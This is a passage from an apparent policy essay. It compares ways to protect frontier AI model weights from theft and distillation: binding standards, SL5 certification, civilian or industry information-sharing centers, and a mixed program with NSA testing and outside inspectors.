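| Civilian lead agency | Months to share information, longer to hire experts | Weak without a new law | Better than the NSA's | Moderate, for taxpayers |
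| Industry-run sharing center | Weeks or months | Only over members | Independent of government but not of developers | Low |
| Mixture | Some parts soon, others in years | Strong where a law applies | Good, if different bodies help and inspect | Highest in total |

Belfield argues for binding standards. Companies would first have to tell the government how they protect their weights, and the rules would become stricter as models became more dangerous. The government could deny advanced chips to companies that refused to comply. Competition is the best argument for this approach, because a developer that isolates its network while its rivals don't may fall behind. Google DeepMind's condition that the whole field adopt SL4 would be hard to meet without a binding rule.

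According to CIO Dive's (2026) report from the Black Hat conference, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross objected that overly prescriptive rules could be obsolete within 48 hours. That might be true of rules that specify software settings, but it is much less convincing for rules on secure buildings and staff vetting, which take years to set up. The disagreement among RAND's experts is a better reason to hesitate over a law, which could force companies to spend billions on the wrong measures.

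Lawmakers could begin by requiring developers to report theft, which would be a small burden. Anthropic (2026) already counts the unauthorized copying of model weights as a "critical safety incident" in its proposed framework for AI policy.

Certification would make security a condition of selling to the government. The draft SL5 standard is the closest existing document to a certification standard, although Thiergart and colleagues wrote it to give companies the option of meeting SL5, not to require it. They based it on a NIST catalogue of security measures that many organizations already use. Contributors included security leaders from Anthropic and OpenAI and Rob Joyce, the former head of the NSA's Cybersecurity Directorate, though they do not necessarily endorse all of it.

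The draft lets a company's own security chief approve its facilities, so it would need outside inspectors before it could serve as a certificate. The threat to stop buying might not be believable, because the NSA kept using Anthropic's models when the Pentagon blacklisted the company.

Banerjee and Aarne favor more civilian leadership. They propose that the Department of Homeland Security set up a center where developers and the security agencies exchange threat intelligence, and that NIST write voluntary standards. A developer could then receive the NSA's warnings without letting the agency see its network. President Trump has also proposed an information-sharing group for the AI industry, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, presented Gold Eagle as an example of what cooperation with industry can achieve, Kapko reported for CyberScoop.

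The main objection is that the civilian agencies lack the NSA's skills and that CISA is short of staff. The agencies would also have to get the intelligence from the NSA, which adds a step. Banerjee and Aarne seem to accept part of this objection, since they would still have intelligence staff carry out the test attacks.

Companies could also run a sharing center themselves. Google's *AI and the future of national security* recommends developing and sharing good practice through two industry groups, the Frontier Model Forum and the Coalition for Secure AI. Sharing is particularly well suited to countering distillation, because all developers want to stop it and each sees only part of a transfer station's traffic. Foreign staff could take part, and the companies wouldn't have to tell an intelligence agency anything.

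Such a center can't make its members spend money on guards or isolated networks, though. VandeHei notes that the developers police their own security, and *Closing the AI Security Gap* says they have powerful incentives to do little more than they do now. Lawyers may also worry about meetings between competitors if the 2015 information-sharing law lapses again on December 11.

A mixture could match each problem to the body best able to deal with it. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national program covering hardware, software, staff and facilities. Nevo helped write the RAND report that introduced the security levels. Thiergart suggested rewarding developers that reach a high level, for example with cheaper electricity or exemptions from building regulations.

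One objection is the cost. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026, so taxpayers could fairly ask why they should pay to guard its servers. Another is that with several agencies involved, each could blame the others after a theft.

A workable mix would therefore need clear limits on each job. The NSA could warn companies and test their defenses under a contract that forbids other uses of what it learns. An industry center could deal with distillation, which the companies know most about. A law could require developers to report thefts and pass regular test attacks but let them choose their own defenses, which would answer much of Cairncross's objection. Inspectors from a body that doesn't use the models would check the results.

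The warnings and test attacks could start within months, but secure buildings and better chips would take longer. Thiergart and colleagues hope to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, at least a year after AI could, by Anthropic's estimate, begin to do the work of top research teams. Developers that wait for a law before they start building will probably be too late to protect the first models that can do that work.
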